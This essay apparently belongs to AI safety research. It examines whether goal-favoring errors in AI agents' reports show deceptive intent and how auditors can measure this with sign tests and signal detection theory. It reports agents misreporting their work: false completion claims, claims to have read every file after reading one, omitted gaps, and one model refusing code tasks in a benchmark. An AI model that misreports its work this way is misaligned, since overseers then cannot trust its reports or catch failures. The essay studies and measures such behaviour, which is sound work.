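# One-sided errors as evidence of deception in language models

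## The argument from one-sided errors to intent

Language models invent citations, agree with users who are wrong, and misdescribe their own work. Researchers disagree about how many of these false statements count as deception, and part of the disagreement is about the direction of the errors. A false statement is goal-favoring if, once believed, it advances the goal the speaker was given or makes that goal look achieved. It is goal-opposing if it sets the goal back or makes it look less achieved than it is. Errors are one-sided when goal-favoring ones outnumber goal-opposing ones by more than the difference in opportunities for each would explain. According to the argument from one-sided errors, this pattern is evidence that the speaker meant to deceive.

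A hypothetical case shows why this argument is appealing. An AI agent (a language model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on its own) is told to make a product test succeed. The test consists of 200 checks on a new thermostat. The agent runs the checks and writes a report. An engineer compares the report with the log and finds twelve misreported results, all of them failures reported as passes. If each error had been equally likely to favor the product or count against it, the chance of all twelve favoring it would be 1 in 4,096. The engineer concludes that the agent lied. She may be right, but the calculation is evidence against only one alternative explanation, that the errors were unbiased.

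### Falsehood, mistake, lie and deception

A falsehood is a statement that does not match the facts, whatever the speaker thought. An honest mistake is a falsehood that the speaker believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying has four conditions: the liar makes a statement, believes it false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies when he invents a hiding place for his comrade, even though he happens to name the right one. Someone who warns of enemy weapons that do not exist is not lying if they believe the warning.

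Under the traditional definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something that one knows or thinks is false. It needs no false statement, but unlike a lie, it has to succeed. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She answers, truthfully, that the ex has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she had a date with the ex last night. An agent that described only the checks the thermostat passed could mislead the engineer in the same way, and she would find no errors to count.

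Philosophers disagree about what counts as deception. Some hold that a person can deceive by accident, while many others keep "deceive" for intentional cases and use "mislead" for the rest. A man who has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe might tell a friend that it is and turn out to be wrong. On one revised definition he deceives her, even though he does not believe his claim is false, because he does not believe it is true either. An agent that writes "pass" beside a check whose result it never read is in much the same position. Deceptive intent is a stricter standard that carelessness about the truth does not meet, because it requires producing a statement one believes is false, or knows is misleading, in order to make someone believe it.

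Applying such a definition to a language model requires establishing what the model takes to be true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, first give a model a task that creates pressure to state something false. They then ask it about the same fact three times in neutral wording, add two indirect yes-or-no questions, and count a consistent answer as the model's belief. If the statement made under pressure contradicts that belief, they score it as a lie. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with the accuracy of beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). The designers wrote the intent to mislead, which is the other half of the definition, into scenarios such as press statements and grant proposals, and did not test for it separately.

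Shkolnikov (2026), an independent researcher, raises another difficulty in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. A later question puts the model into a new state, so the answer shows what the model favors now and may not show what it held earlier. In one experiment, Shkolnikov told two models to choose secretly among ten options and reply only "DONE". When asked afterwards what they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten. When the prompt had fixed the secret choice, they put about 99.9 percent of their answer probability on it. The engineer's case is closer to the second situation, provided the test log is still in the agent's context. Even then, a correct answer would show that the agent can read the log, but not whether it had read those twelve lines correctly when it wrote the report.

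Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) avoid these problems in *AI Deception* by defining deception more broadly. They call a system deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, even if it has no literal beliefs or goals. For managing risk, they argue, what matters is whether people would call the same behavior deceptive in a human. They distinguish deception from confabulation, in which an inaccurate system makes up plausible claims. In their appendix, they add that the false beliefs in their examples are hard to dismiss as coincidental because they are systematically related to outcomes involved in the systems' training or functioning. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, drop the requirement that the system pursue an outcome other than the truth, and count even hallucinated facts as deception.

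If the engineer believes the report and the pattern holds up, the twelve misreports meet Park and colleagues' definition with little further argument, because they are systematic and tend toward a successful test rather than a true report. That definition is a reasonable way to classify a hazard, but meeting it does not establish that the agent knew the thermostat had failed. Anyone who concludes from it that the agent lied has switched to a narrower definition, under which the agent must knowingly and purposely report something false. Only that narrower claim needs an argument from one-sided errors.

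### Three premises

The argument for that narrower claim has three premises.

1. Honest mistakes scatter. A speaker who aims at the truth misses on both sides, roughly in proportion to the chances for each kind of miss.
2. These falsehoods do not scatter. They favor the goal more often than the opportunities would produce.
3. Intent to deceive explains the difference better than any rival does.

The conclusion is an inference to the best explanation, so it can be reasonable and still be wrong. Different facts would defeat each premise.

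Errors can be one-sided without any intent to deceive. A thermometer that reads two degrees high is wrong in the same direction every time. Language models have biases too. Shi and colleagues cite one study in which every model tested overestimated its own chance of success, and another that traced contradictory justifications to a bias toward answering yes or toward answering no. A model that expects to succeed may report success too often without intending to deceive anyone.

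The second fails if the errors are counted badly. Suppose 180 of the 200 checks really failed. Twelve misreports chosen at random would then all favor the thermostat more than a quarter of the time, because there were few passes to misreport as failures. Or suppose the agent misread one column heading and carried the mistake into twelve rows. The engineer should then count the twelve wrong rows as one error. And if she rechecked only the results reported as passes, she could not have found any passes misreported as failures.

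Most of the difficulty lies in the third premise. Evidence shifts the odds between two explanations according to how probable each makes that evidence. If the errors were random, the probability that all twelve would favor the product is 1 in 4,096. If the model intended to deceive, it is close to 1, so the misreports favor intent over random error by a factor of about four thousand. But a habit of reading unclear results as passes also gives the pattern a probability close to 1, so the misreports barely change the odds between habit and intent. They may even shift the odds slightly toward habit, since a careful deceiver would have reason to plant a few errors against the product to seem credible. The premise therefore fails whenever a rival explanation predicts the same pattern about as well and was at least as plausible to begin with. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues,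 2025) nonetheless uses a numerical score to infer "strategic intention" from uneven errors.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute warn against this kind of inference in research on AI scheming generally. They argue that many studies measure models against perfect behavior, although randomness in inputs and outputs would produce imperfect behavior without any bad intent. In one study of models that cheat at chess, the definition of a hack included moves that were merely unexpected, on the ground that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but a bad move would explain those cases equally well. Summerfield and colleagues cite the principle of parsimony from animal research, which holds that researchers should not attribute behavior to a complex mental process when a simpler explanation is available.

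The argument from one-sided errors answers part of this criticism. It compares the model's errors with the null hypothesis that they scatter in both directions, rather than with perfection, and twelve errors out of twelve in the same direction can refute that hypothesis. Parsimony then applies a second time, to the remaining explanations.

### Four explanations for the same twelve errors

Random errors are unrelated to any goal. If the agent in the thermostat case garbled results at random, then all twelve errors favored the product by chance.

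A fixed bias is a tendency to err in the same direction whatever the current goal is. With such a bias, the agent would read doubtful results as passes just as readily if it were told to make the thermostat fail.

A goal-following bias is a tendency to err toward whatever the current goal is, without choosing the falsehood as a means to it. The agent would judge doubtful results to be passes because it was assigned to succeed, but it would never represent a result as a failure and then write the opposite. The human form is motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence in a way that leads to the conclusion they favor, often while believing they are being fair.

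With deceptive intent, the agent would register twelve failures and write "pass" so that the engineer would believe the thermostat works.

Shkolnikov illustrates how an output can look deceptive without any intent behind it. A device composes a statement from two coin flips. One determines whether the statement says the device will trade on insider information, and the other whether it says the device will admit this to the user. One run in four produces a statement that the device will trade and conceal it. Loading the coins to make that combination more common doesn't give the device any intent.

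Shkolnikov then proposes a better test, which compares falsehoods that benefit the speaker with falsehoods that don't. Denying a trade that took place protects the gains, while confessing to a trade that never took place gains nothing, so a preference for the false denial is evidence that the benefit of misleading partly influences the answers. But a fixed bias can still produce this preference. A device that answered "no" to every question about trades would produce false denials and never a false confession. This is a reason to word the question both positively and negatively, as Shkolnikov's experiments do.

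Shi and colleagues offer terms for the same problem. In their example, a model tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and complete the sentence plausibly. It may have access to mixed evidence but agree with the user because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may pursue an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. The output is identical in each case. Shi and colleagues call a misleading output *behavioral* deception when it arises as a side effect of training, and *strategic* deception when the system selects it because it advances an objective. For the strategic label, they ask for functional evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents that misleading the recipient would advance it, and selects the output on that basis.

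Random error and fixed bias sit at the behavioral end of this scale, and deceptive intent sits at the strategic end. Goal-following bias is harder to place because it can satisfy the first condition, since the agent does pursue a successful test, while failing the other two. Shi and colleagues allow for such cases by treating the distinction as a continuum on which weak goal representations may influence an output without full strategic reasoning. They hold that the label applies to the best-supported explanation of an output rather than to the output itself. To find that explanation, they suggest varying the incentive to deceive in experiments, inspecting the model's written reasoning, comparing its stated intentions with its later actions, and probing its internal representations. Counting the errors in each direction under a single goal provides none of this evidence.

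Their survey of 50 benchmarks shows how easily labels can go beyond the evidence. They count 20 as strategic, including MASK, where Ren and colleagues assumed the intent. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Changes to training rewards and better calibration of confidence can reduce behavioral deception. Strategic deception, according to Shi and colleagues, calls for constraints on the system's objectives and ways to detect when its goals diverge from those of its users.

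### What "self-serving" can mean

Calling the twelve misreports "self-serving" groups together different effects that can conflict. A falsehood may advance the assigned goal, make that goal look achieved, benefit the model itself (for instance by raising a score that its training rewards), or please the user. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of accuracy, is an example of the last of these. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey that shares Park and colleagues' main title, includes the third effect in its definition of deception, under which signals lead a receiver to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the AI system.

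Shkolnikov tried to separate the assigned goal from the model's own benefit. He told two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, in the prompt that a trading character called Alpha was fictional, that Alpha's gains did not accrue to them, and that a separate score measured their own performance. The model's score shifted the preference for concealing an insider tip by about 6 percentage points in Gemma and 11 in Qwen, compared with 1 and 3 for Alpha's payoff. Shkolnikov calls the comparison exploratory because the two stakes were not on a common scale and the payoff manipulation was less reliable. The score was also only a line in the prompt, so the experimenter had assigned "the model's own benefit" as well.

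An unfinished task shows the difference between these meanings more clearly. Suppose a company asks an agent to move 10,000 customer records to a new system, and the agent moves 8,000 but reports that the job is done. Real agents also make false claims of this kind. The report makes the goal look achieved, but if the company believes it and switches off the old system, the other 2,000 records are lost. An honest report that the job was unfinished would have served the goal better. The user is pleased only until they discover the loss. Whether the model gains anything depends on whether the report affects a grade or reward, and in ordinary use perhaps it doesn't.

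The opposite error, reporting that 8,000 records had moved when all 10,000 had, would make the work look worse and require little more than a second check by the company. Anyone who counts errors by direction therefore has to decide beforehand whether "favoring the goal" means moving the records or appearing to have moved them. Otherwise, the false "done" counts as both favoring the goal and working against it.

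## Measuring whether errors favor a goal

Suppose the company with the customer records splits the work into 200 jobs, and the agent reports each one as done or not done. An auditor wants to check whether the agent's false reports favor the goal of making the move look complete. Before scoring any reports, she writes down that goal and lists which errors would favor it. A false "done" favors the goal, and a false "not done" opposes it. A wrong date that doesn't change how complete the job looks is neutral, so she leaves it out of the comparison.

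She then has to find out what happened to the records without relying on the agent's account. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used AppWorld, a benchmark of chores in simulated personal apps. Unit tests inspect the final state of the apps, and the agent writes "success" or "fail" in a separate field, so nobody has to interpret its prose. Using another language model as the judge worked much worse. Advani gave five models transcripts of customer-service agents, and none could reliably tell false claims of success from true ones. The best score was 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the task was done, so an auditor who relied on them would miss goal-favoring errors in particular.

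Automatic tests are sometimes wrong too. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested a desktop-operating agent on 361 tasks and recorded 71 failures, one of which came from a bug in the benchmark's scoring code. If an agent truthfully claimed success on such a task, its claim would look like an error that favored its goal.

The auditor also needs to know what information the agent had. In one run in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message and declared the task finished without checking the order. Its claim was false about the order but matched the message. The auditor can compare a report with the final state of the records to see whether it was false, and with the log to see whether the agent had reason to know that. Successful jobs need checking too,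 because *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a report on a successful task can still misdescribe what the agent observed or what a file contains.

### The sign test

Suppose the auditor finds 40 false reports, of which 34 favor the goal and 6 oppose it. The sign test treats each error as a coin toss, with heads for an error that favors the goal, and gives the probability that a fair coin would land heads at least 34 times in 40 tosses. Of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible sequences of 40 tosses, about 4.6 million contain at least 34 heads. If errors were equally likely to go in either direction, the probability of 34 or more favoring the goal would be about 4 in a million.

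The first known use of this calculation was in *Arbuthnot's Argument for Divine Providence* (1710), which applied it to London's christening records. These showed more boys than girls in each of 82 consecutive years. A fair coin would produce that run with a probability of 1 in 2 to the power of 82, and Arbuthnot concluded that providence was responsible. Nicholas Bernoulli disputed the argument in letters of 1712. Arbuthnot's conclusion went well beyond the calculation, which rules out a fair coin but can't explain why the coin is weighted. A coin weighted slightly toward boys would give the same unbroken run, since among thousands of births a year even a small excess shows up nearly every time.

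### Unequal opportunities

An agent's errors may favor one direction for a reason unrelated to how it reports. Suppose the agent failed at 170 of 200 jobs and succeeded at 30. It then had 170 chances to falsely claim success and only 30 to falsely claim failure.

| | Reported "done" | Reported "not done" | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 failed jobs | 34 | 136 | 20% |
| 30 completed jobs | 24 | 6 | 20% |

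The agent misreports one in five successes and one in five failures, so it has no bias toward either kind of error. Because failures make up 85 percent of the jobs, false successes make up 85 percent of the errors. If the auditor repeats the sign test with a coin that lands heads 85 percent of the time, 34 or more heads come up in over half of all trials.

Comparing false successes as a share of failures with false failures as a share of successes corrects for unequal opportunities to make each error. The gap remains in Kumar and colleagues' data. Their agent solved 290 tasks and failed 71. It claimed success on 64 of the failures, or 90 percent, and never declared a failure, so its false-failure rate was zero. Unequal opportunities can't explain that result, because the agent had four times as many chances to report a false failure as a false success. A weaker agent claimed success on 118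 of its 248 failures on the same tasks, or 48 percent. It correctly claimed success on 96 of the 113 tasks it solved, so it falsely reported failure on at most 17, or 15 percent.

Opportunities for error also depend on which answers an agent ever gives. Advani left out two AppWorld agent designs because they always wrote "success" when they finished. Every false status they wrote favored the goal, but an auditor can't learn how an agent judged its work from a status that never varies. The two designs that sometimes wrote "fail", which ran on older models such as GPT-4o, give a fairer comparison. Of the 1,879 failed tasks for which they gave a status, they wrote "success" on 1,425 and "fail" on 454. They did not write "fail" on any of their 589 successes.

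### Sensitivity and criterion

The two error rates still depend on both how well the agent can tell a finished job from an unfinished one and how readily it writes "done". Signal detection theory, a standard tool in research on perception, separates these two properties. In this theory, an observer receives noisy evidence and answers "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold called the criterion. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes the criterion as flexible because an observer can adjust it to the payoffs for different outcomes. Sensitivity is the distance between the evidence a real signal typically produces and the evidence noise produces alone.

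For the auditor, the signal is a completed job. Let H be the share of completed jobs that the agent reports as done, and F the share of failed jobs that it reports as done. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. The formulas for sensitivity, written d′, and for the criterion, c, are

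d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The agent in the table has H = 0.8 and F = 0.2, which gives a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. Suppose a second agent reports 62 of the 170 failed jobs as done and 3 of the 30 completed jobs as not done. Its d′ is 1.63, so it distinguishes the two kinds of job about as well as the first. Its c is −0.47, so it needs less evidence than the first before it writes "done".

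Accuracy alone can hide a difference like this. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the example of two small models deciding whether a request needed a software tool. Their accuracy was almost the same (0.65 and 0.64), but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most requests, including many where it should not have. Dong and colleagues also warn that a criterion estimated from right-or-wrong labels depends on the mix of examples in the test. The auditor therefore shouldn't compare values of c from different sets of jobs.

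Kumar and colleagues' counts give the stronger agent a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.12 and a bias (c) of about −1.35. It almost always claimed success, whether or not it had succeeded. That alone doesn't make it dishonest, because an agent that succeeds four times in five and can't tell which tasks it failed makes the fewest errors by always claiming success. Every error it makes then favors the goal.

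The prompt also affects the criterion. Kumar and colleagues told the agent to report failure only for unrecoverable errors, which probably discouraged it from reporting failure. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether attempts to bias a model's answers affect only the criterion. In the 14 comparisons where neither condition had pushed the answers to an extreme, the criterion shifted reliably every time, while d′ did so in only 3. The paper concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and the prompt together. An auditor who measures a c of −1.35 under one set of instructions therefore can't assume that the agent will have the same c under another.

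The formulas give no finite result for an agent that never reports a success as a failure, because H = 1 and z(1) is infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which applies the same formulas to models' refusals of unsafe requests, uses a standard correction that adds half an observation to each cell of the table. The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for completed and failed jobs, but *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found unequal variation in every model it tested. When the variation is unequal, a change in readiness to say "done" can look like a change in sensitivity, and the auditor would need reports at several levels of confidence to tell the two apart.

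The main limit on using c to infer intent is that it "collects every bias in the response", as Dong and colleagues write. This includes a preference for one answer word, which researchers can partly remove by reversing the question. Biased reading of doubtful results and deliberate misreporting can also produce the same H and F, and therefore the same c. Researchers who study animal perception face a similar problem. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* explains that a simple two-choice task can't show whether a shift in an animal's choices toward one option comes from a change in its perception or in its decision rule. An earlier version, *How to reward animals based on their subjective percepts*, states that researchers can separate these biases by using two conditions if they know how the biases in one relate to those in the other.

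### Comparing errors that pay with errors that don't

Research on human cheating estimates how many of a person's profitable errors are ordinary slips by adding a condition in which errors earn nothing. Galil, Gidron and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive strategies for managing cheating*, showed 133 adults a sun and a moon of different sizes and told them to click the button for the larger one. Clicks earned nothing in the no-gain block, while in the gain block the sun button paid 1 shekel and the moon button 0.1, whether or not the click was correct. Clicking the sun when the moon was larger was a high-gain error, and the reverse was a low-gain error, which paid less than the correct answer and was presumably an accident.

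With nothing at stake, participants made the two errors about equally often. Once the clicks paid, high-gain errors rose and low-gain errors didn't. The experiment needs both comparisons. A preference for the sun button would have appeared in the no-gain block, and general carelessness in the gain block would have raised both kinds of error. As a formula, the excess is

(high-gain errors with pay − high-gain errors without pay) − (low-gain errors with pay − low-gain errors without pay)

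Galil and colleagues also calculated a score for each participant. They used the participant's high-gain errors in the no-gain block to predict the same errors in the gain block, and called the difference between the actual and predicted numbers self-serving mistakes. This adjusts for some people making more mistakes than others. But the differences average zero across the group, so the score ranks participants against one another and doesn't show how many errors anyone made on purpose.

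Galil and colleagues interpret the excess as cheating. Because the median participant made high-gain errors on about 4 percent of trials, they conclude that most people cheated a little. The comparison supports the weaker claim that the money changed which errors people made. Money might pull a person's eyes or hand toward the sun before they have decided anything. Galil and colleagues also count it as a self-serving mistake when someone puts in less effort because an error would pay. So removing the impulsive slips would still leave motivated carelessness mixed with deliberate cheating. The no-gain block always came first, but this is a smaller concern because fatigue should have increased low-gain errors too.

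Other experiments allow for honest error in simpler ways. In the Dots Game, participants say which side of a screen shows more dots and earn more for answering "right". *Replicating and extending the effects of auditory religious cues on dishonest behavior* divides the number of wrong "right" answers by 120, the number of trials in which the left side had more dots. This corrects for unequal opportunities, but the average of 27 percent still includes honest misjudgments. *Beyond monetary value* calls participants dishonest only if they cheat on more than two trials in a block, which makes the same allowance for careful and careless people. In *Neural Representation in mPFC Reveals Hidden Selfish Motivation in White Lies*, incorrect reports became more common as more points were available, which slips unrelated to gain would not explain. Dice-reporting experiments use the known odds of a fair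 die as their baseline.

For the record-moving agent, the no-gain block could be the same 200 logs without the assignment. The auditor would ask the agent to classify each log as done or not done, keeping the wording and length as close to the original as possible. If the agent wrote a false "done" as often without the assignment as with it, the way it reads logs would be enough to explain the errors. If it did so more often when told to finish the work, the assignment would have some influence, which could reflect a goal-following bias or deceptive intent. A stronger version of this comparison would reverse the goal, so that a false "not done" would favor it.

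### Many errors from one cause

The sign test treats every error as independent. Suppose 30 of the 34 false successes came from one script that returned an empty file, which the agent took to mean that nothing had gone wrong. Counting each cause once gives 5 errors that favor the goal and 6 that oppose it, so the errors are no longer one-sided.

The errors of Kumar and colleagues' agent had a shared cause of this kind. A separate component, the gate, classified each task as possible or impossible before the agent began. The gate let through seven impossible tasks, and the agent falsely claimed success on all of them. In four of the seven, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the task couldn't be done but then deferred to the gate, as its prompt had instructed. An auditor who counted the seven false claims as independent choices would overstate the evidence.

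Grouping errors by cause keeps the auditor from counting thirty errors with one cause as thirty independent observations. It doesn't favor the innocent explanation, since one decision to deceive could also produce thirty false lines. When errors only partly share a cause, a standard formula approximates the number of independent observations as n / [1 + (m − 1)r], where n is the number of errors, m the size of each group and r the correlation within groups. Forty errors in groups of eight, with a correlation of 0.5, carry about as much information as nine independent ones.

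### Audits that look for one kind of error

An auditor with limited time might recheck only the jobs that the agent reported as done. For the unbiased agent in the table, she would recheck 58 reports and find 34 errors, all favoring the goal. This agent errs equally often in both directions, but her result would be as one-sided as 34 heads in a row, which a fair coin gives about once in 17 billion attempts.

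Much of the evidence on agents' misreports comes from searches that are more likely to find overstated work than understated work. According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, an earlier study of developers' conversations with coding agents identified false reports from developers' corrections and objections. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) draws on users' own accounts and counts 679 in which an agent misrepresented what it had done. People have more reason to complain when work reported as done is missing than when finished work is reported as unfinished. Companies' own audits often specify in advance one direction of error to look for. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic's model documentation includes scores for "false completion claims" and that OpenAI's lists "overclaiming success".

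A safety team has good reason to look for the more dangerous error first, but to measure which way the errors lean, the auditor also needs a random sample of the "not done" reports. Ideally, the person who checks each job shouldn't know what the agent claimed. The auditor could examine all 58 "done" reports and a random half of the 142 "not done" reports, then double the number of errors found in the second group.

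### Labels chosen after the fact

Many errors have no obvious direction. If the agent reports that a job took two hours when it took four, the error could make the work look efficient or make the agent look careless about checking. Suppose the auditor has 40 errors, of which 10 clearly favor the goal, 10 clearly oppose it and 20 could go either way. If she already suspects deception and counts the ambiguous ones as favorable, she gets 30 out of 40. Under the sign test, the probability of getting at least 30 favorable errors by chance is about 1 in 900, but her suspicion determined half of the labels.

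An auditor can also be too flexible about what the direction of the errors means. If she calls goal-favoring errors lies and goal-opposing errors a deceiver's camouflage, no result could count against her suspicion of deception. If she would have treated a large excess in either direction as suspicious, she should at least double the probability from the sign test, which raises it from 4 in a million to 8 in a million.

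Kumar and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in their failure alarm, which monitors an agent for signs of trouble. Before running the monitoring experiments, they fixed the list of phrases that would count as signs of difficulty. They also decided in advance whether a high or a low value of each signal would indicate risk. The equivalent for a count of errors by direction is a written list of error types, each with a label, and a rule that ambiguous cases are labeled "neutral" or given to a second person who doesn't know which goal the agent had.

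## What AI agents misreport about their own work

The second premise of the argument is that an agent's falsehoods favor its goal more often than its opportunities for error would lead us to expect. Several studies from 2026 compared agents' reports with records of their work and found many overclaims, reports that state more than the record shows. Confirming the premise also requires looking for underclaims, reports that state less than the record shows, and most of these studies weren't designed to find them.

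### Agents that claim to have read every file

OverclaimBench, the set of tests in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, grew out of a complaint by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that agents oversell incomplete work. Each test gives an agent files to review and asks for a one-page brief. The tasks are to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review an infrastructure configuration (100 files), decide whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files), vet a set of mathematical proofs (240 files), and plan a software team's next round of work from its backlog (519 documents).

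The researchers ran each of twelve models 20 times on each of these tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts didn't pressure the agents to cut corners or hide anything, and they asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review. The eight proprietary models could fit every collection in their context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so they didn't have to skip files for lack of room.

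A program checked which files each agent had looked at. It counted a file as touched if the agent's tools had returned at least one line that appeared in no other file, whether the agent had opened the file, searched it or printed it in bulk. Seeing only the file's name didn't count. This standard is lenient, since one line out of hundreds is enough.

If an agent had touched every file, the program labeled the run "all files touched" and nobody examined the report. Otherwise, a language model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read the agent's final message and saved report alongside the list of touched and untouched files. It chose "explicit overclaim" if the agent claimed to have read files in full but had never touched at least one of them. It chose "omission" if the agent made no such claim but didn't mention that it had skipped files, and "admission" if the agent disclosed this. When the researchers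 had the judge repeat each verdict eight times, all eight agreed for 91.1 percent of the reports. This shows that the judge was consistent, but not that its labels were correct.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9 percent). They explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8 percent of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5 percent, and disclosed it in 19.6 percent.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed completeness | Left gap unmentioned | Disclosed gap |
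|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 58% | 8% | 33% |
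| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Models differ in how they mislead as well as how often. Grok-4.6 rarely claimed falsely that a review was complete, but in two thirds of its incomplete reviews it didn't mention that anything was missing. An auditor who counted only false statements would overlook these omissions and rank it first for accuracy. When Claude Opus 5 left a review incomplete, it always either said so or falsely claimed that the review was complete.

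Some of the omissions contain no error. In one release check, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling a module doesn't show the agent its text, and the agent had never opened 85 of them. Such a report can mislead, but the sign test counts only errors. The relevant figure for testing the second premise is therefore the 52.8 percent, not the 80.4 percent that the researchers call misleading.

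Some agents explicitly claimed a complete review after reading very little of the material. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 accessed only one of 240 files and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Across the benchmark, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Losing track of a few files would explain the second group's claims much better than the first's.

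The false claims also hid real failures. The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each collection. Agents that explicitly overclaimed missed 58.2 percent of them, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had touched every file. Agents that disclosed a gap missed even more, 76.8 percent, but they had warned their readers. Most misses happened because agents hadn't read the relevant material. They reported a defect 83.2 percent of the time when all the evidence for it had reached them, and 1.8 percent of the time when it hadn't.

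This case is ambiguous in the same way as the customer records. Saying "I read everything" helps if the goal was to produce a brief that looks complete, but hinders the goal of finding defects, because a reader who believes the claim has no reason to look again.

OverclaimBench could not have detected an underclaim. If an agent had read every file but described its review as partial, the program would have labeled the run "all files touched" and the judge would not have seen the report. An agent that disclosed a gap but exaggerated it would have received the label "admission", the same label as an agent that described its gap correctly.

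For the errors to be balanced, the benchmark would have had to miss about 116 underclaims. This estimate counts only the runs in which the agent read every unique line, which make up 19.3 percent of the total, or about 220. It leaves out other runs because an agent that touched every file may have seen only one line of each, and so might be right to call its review partial. To match the rate of explicit overclaims, agents would have had to describe about half of those 220 reviews as incomplete. That seems unlikely, but nobody has checked.

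The rates also depend on the choice of tasks. The researchers used large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones "did not reliably elicit the behavior", and they refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. Current agents often overclaim under these conditions, but the benchmark can't measure how often they do so in ordinary work.

### Complaints from real coding sessions

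*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed logs of 20,574 real coding-agent sessions that developers had made public. A language model searched the logs for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass removed episodes that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these and judged 93 percent to be genuine.

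The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58 percent of the episodes, or about 3,600. This is a share of complaints, not of all sessions. The share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of complaints per user message fell. The rise was not statistically significant within either editor-based or command-line sessions. Some of it may reflect the growing number of command-line sessions, where misreporting makes up a larger share of complaints.

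This count was unlikely to include underclaims. Tang and colleagues define the category as misreporting the status of the agent's work, which could cover underclaims, but they describe its contents as premature claims of success, completion or readiness. They could also find only errors that drew a written objection, and overclaims draw one more often. They acknowledge that their data leave out problems that developers quietly work around.

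*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examines some of the same complaints more closely. It starts with 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' annotations of misreporting and keeps only the cases in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims classified this way, 69.3 percent overstated the success of the task. Because the claims come from Tang and colleagues' episodes, this result does not independently confirm their evidence.

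The overstatements took several forms. In 110 claims, the agent said that something was complete when a required part was missing. In 71, it said its code did something that the code failed to do in some of the cases the claim covered. In 56, it treated a real but limited result as proof of a broader claim. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong place, so the pull request the user wanted to update had not changed.

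The other 30.7 percent of claims include misread measurements, results credited to the wrong file and unsupported explanations of why something broke. Many of these errors don't obviously favor or disfavor the agent. In one case, an agent created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when the true total was 10. The higher figure could make the agent look productive or the backlog look worse. Because the 30.7 percent were not underclaims, the 69.3 percent figure doesn't mean there were about seven overclaims for every three underclaims.

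The researchers built their categories from the claims themselves, so a category for understated success could have emerged, but none did. This would be stronger evidence for the second premise if the claims had been selected at random. Instead, a claim was included only if it fit a category made up mostly of premature success claims, the user then challenged it, and the agent then admitted the error. Overclaims are more likely to meet the first two conditions.

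In the same study, the researchers also drew 500 sessions at random, took at most one work report from each, and compared the claims in 435 reports with the records of the work. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24 percent) and three or more in 57. Because this sample didn't depend on user complaints, it is a better guide than the 339 claims to how often agents misreport, at least among developers who publish their logs.

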